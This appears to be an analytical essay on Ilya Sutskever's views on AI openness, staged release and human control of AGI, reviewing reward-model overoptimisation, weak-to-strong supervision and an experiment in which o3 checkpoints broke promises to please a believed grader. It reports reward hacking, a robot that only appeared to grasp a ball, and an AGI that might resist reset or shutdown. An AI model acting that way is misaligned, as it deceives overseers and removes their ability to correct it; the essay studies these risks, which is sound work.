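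GROVER's developers had found that the best detector of a model's text was the model itself, so they objected that withholding models would weaken the defence against them. OpenAI replied that releasing a model also enables misuse, and that no defence is impenetrable. In OpenAI's tests, a detector based on RoBERTa also beat one of equal size based on GPT-2, which weakens the case for releasing a model as a defence, at least for GPT-2.

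### Sharing models and sharing ideas

Fridman worried that a race between companies would stop them from sharing ideas, which he said he loved doing as an academic. Sutskever hoped for a narrower exchange, in which people could discuss models with colleagues elsewhere and get their views on what to do. He said companies should gradually build trust because they were all making increasingly powerful technology.

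In January 2016, weeks after OpenAI's launch, Sutskever had already told his co-founders Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman in an email that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "open" in the company's name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He thought sharing everything was right in the short and perhaps medium term, because it helped with recruitment. OpenAI published the email in 2024 during a dispute with Musk.

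In March 2023, OpenAI launched GPT-4 without revealing its size, its training data or how it was built. When The Verge asked Sutskever why the company had changed its approach to sharing research, he said "We were wrong" and argued that it made no sense to open-source an extremely powerful AI. This answer is puzzling because the email shows that he had seen openness as temporary all along. He also said that competition was, for now, a stronger reason than safety for keeping GPT-4's details private.

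Safety and business interests can both favour secrecy, so outsiders often can't tell which one motivated it. The safety explanation is more believable for GPT-2 than for GPT-4, because OpenAI had no commercial product based on GPT-2 to protect, published a paper explaining how the model worked, and eventually released the model itself.

By November 2025, Sutskever was keeping some of his ideas private. When Patel asked how to make models learn as reliably as people do, he said he had many opinions but lived in a world where "not all machine learning ideas are discussed freely". He blamed "circumstances" and did not mention safety.

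### Cooperation between rivals

He still expected companies to cooperate on safety, even if they kept their methods secret. He told Patel that fierce competitors were starting to cooperate, as he had predicted in a talk some three years earlier, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had taken "a first small step". He was almost certainly referring to that summer's joint exercise, in which each company ran its own safety tests on the other's models with some safeguards relaxed. They published the results in August 2025.

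Anthropic found OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 surprisingly willing to help with clearly harmful requests, but OpenAI's reasoning model o3 matched or beat Anthropic's models in most of Anthropic's tests. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models declined up to 70% of the questions in a test for made-up facts. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini declined fewer questions and got more wrong.

Publishing flaws in a rival's product, and letting the rival do the same, requires some of the trust that Sutskever called for in 2020. It was also an improvement on 2019, when OpenAI struggled to find out how far other groups had got with replicating GPT-2 and often did not know whom to ask. But the two companies tested models that were already on the market, whereas GPT-2's partners examined the full model before its release, when their findings could still affect the decision to release it.

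### SSI's plan to release nothing until the end

In 2024, SSI planned to sell nothing until its superintelligence was ready. Sequoia Capital, one of its investors, calls it a "straight-shot" lab with "one goal and one product". Fortune (2024) reported that the founders promised "no distraction by management overhead or product cycles".

When Patel asked in November 2025 whether this was still the plan, Sutskever answered "Maybe". He still liked staying out of the "rat race", because competing in a market forces a company into difficult trade-offs. But he said SSI might change course, both because superintelligence might take a long time to build and because it is useful for the world to see powerful AI before then.

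To explain the second reason, he compared reading an essay about what AI will do with watching an AI do it. He thought that most people, including most who work on AI, could not really imagine a much more powerful system, just as the young struggle to imagine being old and frail. He predicted that once people saw one, companies would become "much more paranoid" about safety, and governments and the public would want to act. Over the past year he had therefore come to put more weight on deploying AI "incrementally and in advance", and he said this might affect SSI's plans.

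Patel gave another argument for gradual release. Aeroplanes and the Linux operating system became safer mostly because people used them, noticed failures and fixed them, and he saw no reason why superintelligence should be different. Sutskever replied that even a straight shot to superintelligence would include a gradual release, and that the only question was what to release first. He pictured something like a brilliant 15-year-old who knows little but can learn any job, so its deployment would involve a period of trial and error.

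This would be a harder test of staged release than GPT-2 was. Each version of GPT-2 stayed the same after OpenAI published it, so what researchers learned about a version in May was still true of it in November. A system that keeps learning while it works could change after testing, so its testers would have to keep checking it.

SSI had published no model, product or paper in its first two years, according to FutureSearch's *Will Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) publicly release or announce any AI model* (2026). On 26 August 2026, Globes reported that Gavin Baker, whose fund has invested in SSI, expected the company to launch its first language model by early the following week. Some AI experts claimed that people close to Sutskever were already testing the model in secret. No public launch appears to have followed, and SSI has not said who would get access to it or on what terms.

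## Human control of AGI, as he saw it in 2020 and in 2025

Late in the 2020 interview, Fridman asked Sutskever what he would do after spending an evening talking to the first AGI. Sutskever said that in his ideal world, humanity would be like the board of a company and the AGI would be like its chief executive. Each country or city could have its own AGI, which would carry out what the people there voted for. He said this would "take the democratic process to the next level".

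He and Fridman then suggested that the board could fire its AGI chief executive by pressing a reset button that re-randomises the system's parameters, which hold everything it has learned. This is more drastic than firing a person, because it leaves only an untrained network. A city that relied on its AGI to run the hospitals and the power supply would hesitate to press the button. The analogy also doesn't cover what happens when two cities vote for incompatible things and each sends its AGI to get them.

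Fridman asked whether it would always be possible to press the button. Sutskever instead replied that it was "definitely possible" to build AI systems that "will want to be controlled by their humans".

### The comparison with parents

Sutskever explained that parents generally want their children to succeed and don't find it a burden to feed and dress them. He believed "with high conviction" that people could design an AGI with a similarly deep drive to help humans flourish, and that it would be "delighted to fulfill" that drive.

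Parental care proves that a capable mind can put great effort into the good of a much less capable one without being forced to. But evolution produced that care by means nobody has copied, so it doesn't follow that engineers can produce it too. Sutskever's argument about the ten-layer network had the same gap, which Martens's result filled, but in 2020 he had no comparable result for an AGI's desires.

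He later came close to conceding this. In November 2025 he said on Patel's podcast that it was "really mysterious how evolution encodes high-level desires". A taste for good food is easy to explain, because smell is a chemical and the genome can wire a sensor to the brain's reward system. No sensor detects whether other people think well of you. The brain has to work that out from many pieces of information, yet nearly everyone cares about it. Sutskever had wondered whether evolution picks a spot in the brain and makes us care about whatever fires there. He rejected the idea because people who lose half their brain in childhood still have all the usual regions in the remaining half. But he also thought evolution had instilled these desires quickly and very reliably, so the method may turn out to be simple.

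A bigger problem with the comparison is that children don't control their parents. A loving parent takes a three-year-old to the dentist even if the child screams. The analogy therefore supports an AGI that wants good things for people, but if humans are to act as its board, the AGI must accept their orders. These can conflict. A system that wanted above all to help humans flourish would have a reason to prevent a reset if it expected its replacement to help them less.

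### A reward learned from human judgments

When asked for specific mechanisms, Sutskever restated the question in terms of reinforcement learning (RL), as how to get a system to maximise a reward function that is itself learned. He said people are already like that, because their reward function is internal. He then sketched a possible process, stressing that it was only an example.

Write *s* for a situation and *h(s)* for how good people judge it to be. People first judge many situations. Developers then train a separate model, *r*, to predict those judgments, so that *r(s)* is close to *h(s)* even for situations nobody has judged. Sutskever wanted this model to be as objective as possible. Finally, a more capable RL system learns whatever behaviour makes this sum as large as possible, on average, over the situations that its actions lead to:

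r(s₁) + r(s₂) + r(s₃) + …

Much of this already existed. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, showed people two short segments of a system's behaviour and asked which was better. Their reward model gives each segment a total score, and the difference between the totals predicts the choice:

probability of preferring A = 1 / (1 + e^−(total of A − total of B))

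If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the reward model predicts that a person will choose A 73% of the time. When the person chooses B, training lowers A's score and raises B's. An RL system then learns to get high scores from the reward model. Christiano and colleagues kept updating the reward model while the RL system trained. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for such methods, points out that this keeps changing the reward the system is learning to maximize. In Sutskever's sketch, the judge is trained separately. Companies now use the general approach, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to train assistants such as ChatGPT.

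### Why a learned reward can fail

The RL system has access only to *r*, not *h*. Where *r* is too high, the system is rewarded for something people wouldn't have wanted, and the harder it optimises, the more likely it is to find such cases.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human judgments are expensive, so they replaced people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a language model's answers to score well on a smaller reward model, and scored the results with the large one. As optimisation continued, the large model's scores rose, peaked and then fell.

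One of their methods was to generate *n* answers to each prompt and keep the one that the smaller reward model scored highest. If *d* measures how far this shifts the answers from what the language model would normally produce (it is the square root of a standard measure called KL divergence), then

gain in true score = d × (α − β × d)

where α and β are constants fitted to the results. The gain is largest at d = α/2β. At twice that distance it is gone, and beyond that the answers are worse than if nobody had optimised them at all. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of *n* up to 1,000, then tested it successfully at up to 60,000.

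Random errors alone would not make the true score fall. If a judge's errors vary as much as real quality does, about half of any improvement in the judge's score is still real. Gao and colleagues think the true score falls because optimisation produces answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model keeps giving them higher scores after extra words have stopped helping.

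One result is good news for Sutskever's scheme, in which the RL system is more capable than its judge. A language model with 6 billion parameters exploited the reward model no more than one with 1.2 billion did. But the experiment compared only two sizes, and neither model could deliberately manipulate its judge. Gao and colleagues warned that their trends might no longer hold once models can. Their setup also left out people's mistakes. In one of OpenAI's early experiments with human feedback, a robot hand learned only to appear to grasp a ball.

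Collecting more comparisons helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the best achievable gain grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million therefore raises that gain by only about 41%. They advise letting a system move away from its starting behaviour only as far as the data supports.

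More worryingly, the RL system might learn to seek the grader's approval, whatever the grader approves of. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, using unreleased versions of OpenAI's o3 that were saved during RL training and had no safety training. They trained one copy on made-up documents implying that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and another on documents implying the reverse. They then gave both copies a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise.

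In a version from late in training, the copy that believed the grader rewarded finishing broke the promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the other copy. In an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so RL had made the model more sensitive to what it believed the grader rewarded. That RL run was meant to build capabilities, and its grader was not a model of human values like the one Sutskever had in mind. But the result still bears on his claim, because a system that wants to be controlled behaves the same as one that wants a high score for as long as the grader rewards obedience.

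Paul Christiano, lead author of the 2017 paper, now heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board. According to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, he thinks better graders will help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. In the interview, Christiano gave roughly a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down. He put the risk of an AI takeover in that year at "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". Christiano's view doesn't contradict Sutskever, who said only that a controllable AGI was possible, since such a design could still arrive too late.

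### Weak supervisors for strong models

The 2020 sketch also depends on people being able to tell good situations from bad ones. They may not be able to once an AI writes a million lines of code that no human can follow. In July 2023, OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work on this problem. Sutskever led it with Jan Leike, who co-wrote the 2017 paper. The company promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, and gave the team four years.

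Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, with Sutskever and Leike among the authors, found a way to study the problem before superhuman models exist. They let a small model play the part of the human supervisor. They trained it on correct answers to a task, then had it label new examples, mistakes included. A much stronger model trained on those labels. For comparison, they also trained the strong model on correct answers, to see the best it could do. The measure of success was the share of the gap that the strong model closed:

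(strong model with weak labels − weak model) / (strong model with correct labels − weak model)

If the weak model gets 60% right and the strong model could get 90%, then the strong model has closed half the gap when it gets 75% after learning from the weak one.

That was about the typical result when a small relative of GPT-4, at the level of GPT-2, supervised GPT-4 on standard language tasks. The strong model hadn't simply copied its supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues think this is because it had already learned a lot about the tasks in pre-training, so the labels only had to bring that knowledge out. When they also rewarded the strong model for confident predictions, which makes it easier to depart from a wrong label, it closed nearly 80% of the gap.

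However, no method worked in every setting, and the results were particularly poor on reward modelling, where the model learns to predict which answers people prefer. Sutskever's 2020 sketch depends on reward modelling. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

Even the good results may overstate how well the method works. GPT-4 was trained on a huge amount of text by people who could do these tasks well, and no such text will exist for superhuman work. A future model will also have learned a great deal about how people think, so it may imitate its human supervisors' errors more easily than GPT-4 imitated a small model's. The experiment still improves on the parent analogy because it produces a number that researchers can try to raise.

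OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after Sutskever and Leike had left.

### Values that generalize

In November 2025 Sutskever told Patel that an AI's ability to learn human values is fragile, and so is its ability to optimise them. He suggested that both problems might be examples of unreliable generalization, the same weakness he thought made models learn so much worse than people. He asked what would happen if generalization were much better, and said nobody could answer yet.

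The diagnosis fits Gao and colleagues' results well, since their reward models failed on answers unlike the training data, but it fits the o3 experiment less well. If the grader and the developers agree on every training example, "do what the grader rewards" and "do what the developers want" fit the data equally well, and a model could generalize either rule perfectly. Better generalization would help only if it also favoured the rule the developers intended.

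He had also become less sure about RL. He worried that a sufficiently powerful system could pursue a sensible goal so single-mindedly that "we might not like the results". He said it was perhaps better not to build an RL agent in the usual sense. He called people "semi-RL agents", who pursue one reward until they tire of it and then pursue another. An AI that tired of its reward might stop before optimisation did harm, though he didn't say how to build one.

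### Sentient life, and a cap on power

Sutskever told Patel that companies should aspire to build an AI that is "robustly aligned to care about sentient life specifically". He thought this might be easier than making it care about humans alone, "because the AI itself will be sentient". He suggested that people feel some empathy for animals because we understand others with the same brain circuits we use to understand ourselves. An AI might come to care about other sentient beings in the same way.

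Patel objected that most sentient beings would then be AIs, trillions of them and eventually quadrillions, so this was a strange goal for anyone who wanted humans to stay in control. Sutskever accepted the point about numbers and said, "It's possible it's not the best criterion". He still thought the idea had merit and belonged on a short list for companies to consider. He also said it would help if the power of the most powerful superintelligence were "somehow capped", but he wasn't sure how to do that.

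This reply is weak because a cap limits how much damage a system can do if it favours other AIs over people, but doesn't give it a reason to favour people. The empathy argument is also weak, because human empathy for animals hasn't stopped people from farming them by the billion.

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Sutskever's old company, also proposed a cap on superintelligence. AI companies would agree on limits to how capable it may become relative to people, and the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that they suggested measuring capability by how well a model predicts text, but didn't say where the first limit should be or who would enforce it. That measure could underrate the kind of superintelligence Sutskever expects, which would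 start out knowing little and learn very fast.

His premise that AI will be sentient goes well beyond what he told Fridman. In 2020 he said it was "definitely possible" that AI systems would be conscious. He argued that humans are conscious, so if artificial networks are similar enough to the brain, some conscious ones should be possible. Fridman teased him for relying on existence proofs, and Sutskever said it was the best answer he could give. He expected AI progress to stall at some point if the brain had some further ingredient, which he thought unlikely. But progress would stall without that ingredient only if intelligence required it, and a system might be very capable without feeling anything.

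By 2025 Sutskever had gone from saying that AI sentience was possible to saying that AI will be sentient, but he gave no new argument for this. The claim also matters more now, because his reason for thinking that care for sentient life is the easier goal depends on it. It also makes the reset button he described in 2020 harder to defend, because re-randomising a sentient AI might amount to killing it, and an AI that cared about all sentient life might try to stop that.

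### "Great, keep it up"

Sutskever still included democracy in 2025, when he said the first superintelligence should care for sentient life, care for people, be democratic, or some combination of these. But he also described a danger that applies directly to his board. In his example, every person has an AI that earns money for them and argues for their interests in politics. The AI writes a little report on what it has done, and the person says "Great, keep it up". He said that person is no longer a participant, and he called this "a precarious place to be in".

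The voters in his 2020 picture are in the same position. They choose what the AGI should do, but it does the work and understands it far better than they do. They would probably depend on its reports to judge whether it had done well, so they could vote every year and be free to press the button at any time without knowing when they should.

His own answer, which he said he didn't like, was for people to become part AI through a much better version of Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain implant. A person would then understand whatever the AI understood, without having to rely on its reports. But there would no longer be one party overseeing another.

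### Who would hold the power

Fridman also asked whether Sutskever could give up control of an AGI himself. Sutskever said he would find it "trivial", and that the position Fridman described sounded terrifying. He said it was an open question whether most people in the field would do the same, but that people can be better than we think when it counts.

Nobody can check a promise like that in advance, but Sutskever's record is relevant. Altman later testified that in 2017 Musk wanted complete control of a for-profit company that OpenAI's founders were planning (Bloomberg Government, 2026, *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*). In an email that September, since released through the litigation between Musk and OpenAI, Sutskever objected that the plan could let Musk use an AGI to become a dictator. He testified in May 2026 that Musk's push for a controlling stake "just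 felt aggressive to me" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). The jury rejected Musk's lawsuit that month (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

In November 2023, Sutskever and three other OpenAI directors voted to remove Altman as chief executive. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) describes his testimony that he had considered this for at least a year. At the board's request, he had compiled a 52-page document accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". He testified that Altman's conduct was not conducive to any grand goal, including safe AGI. Altman denies being dishonest. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Sutskever signed a letter supporting Altman's return. He testified that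 he did so to keep the company from being destroyed. Altman returned within five days. Sutskever lost his board seat and left OpenAI the following May.

Both episodes fit his claim to dislike concentrated power, though he wasn't asked to give up much of his own in either. The 2023 vote is more relevant to his picture of people controlling an AGI as a board controls a chief executive. OpenAI's directors had the formal right to fire their chief executive, and a senior insider to tell them what his reports left out. They fired him, but the decision failed because too many people depended on him. Far more people would depend on an AGI that ran a country, and its board might have no insider to consult.
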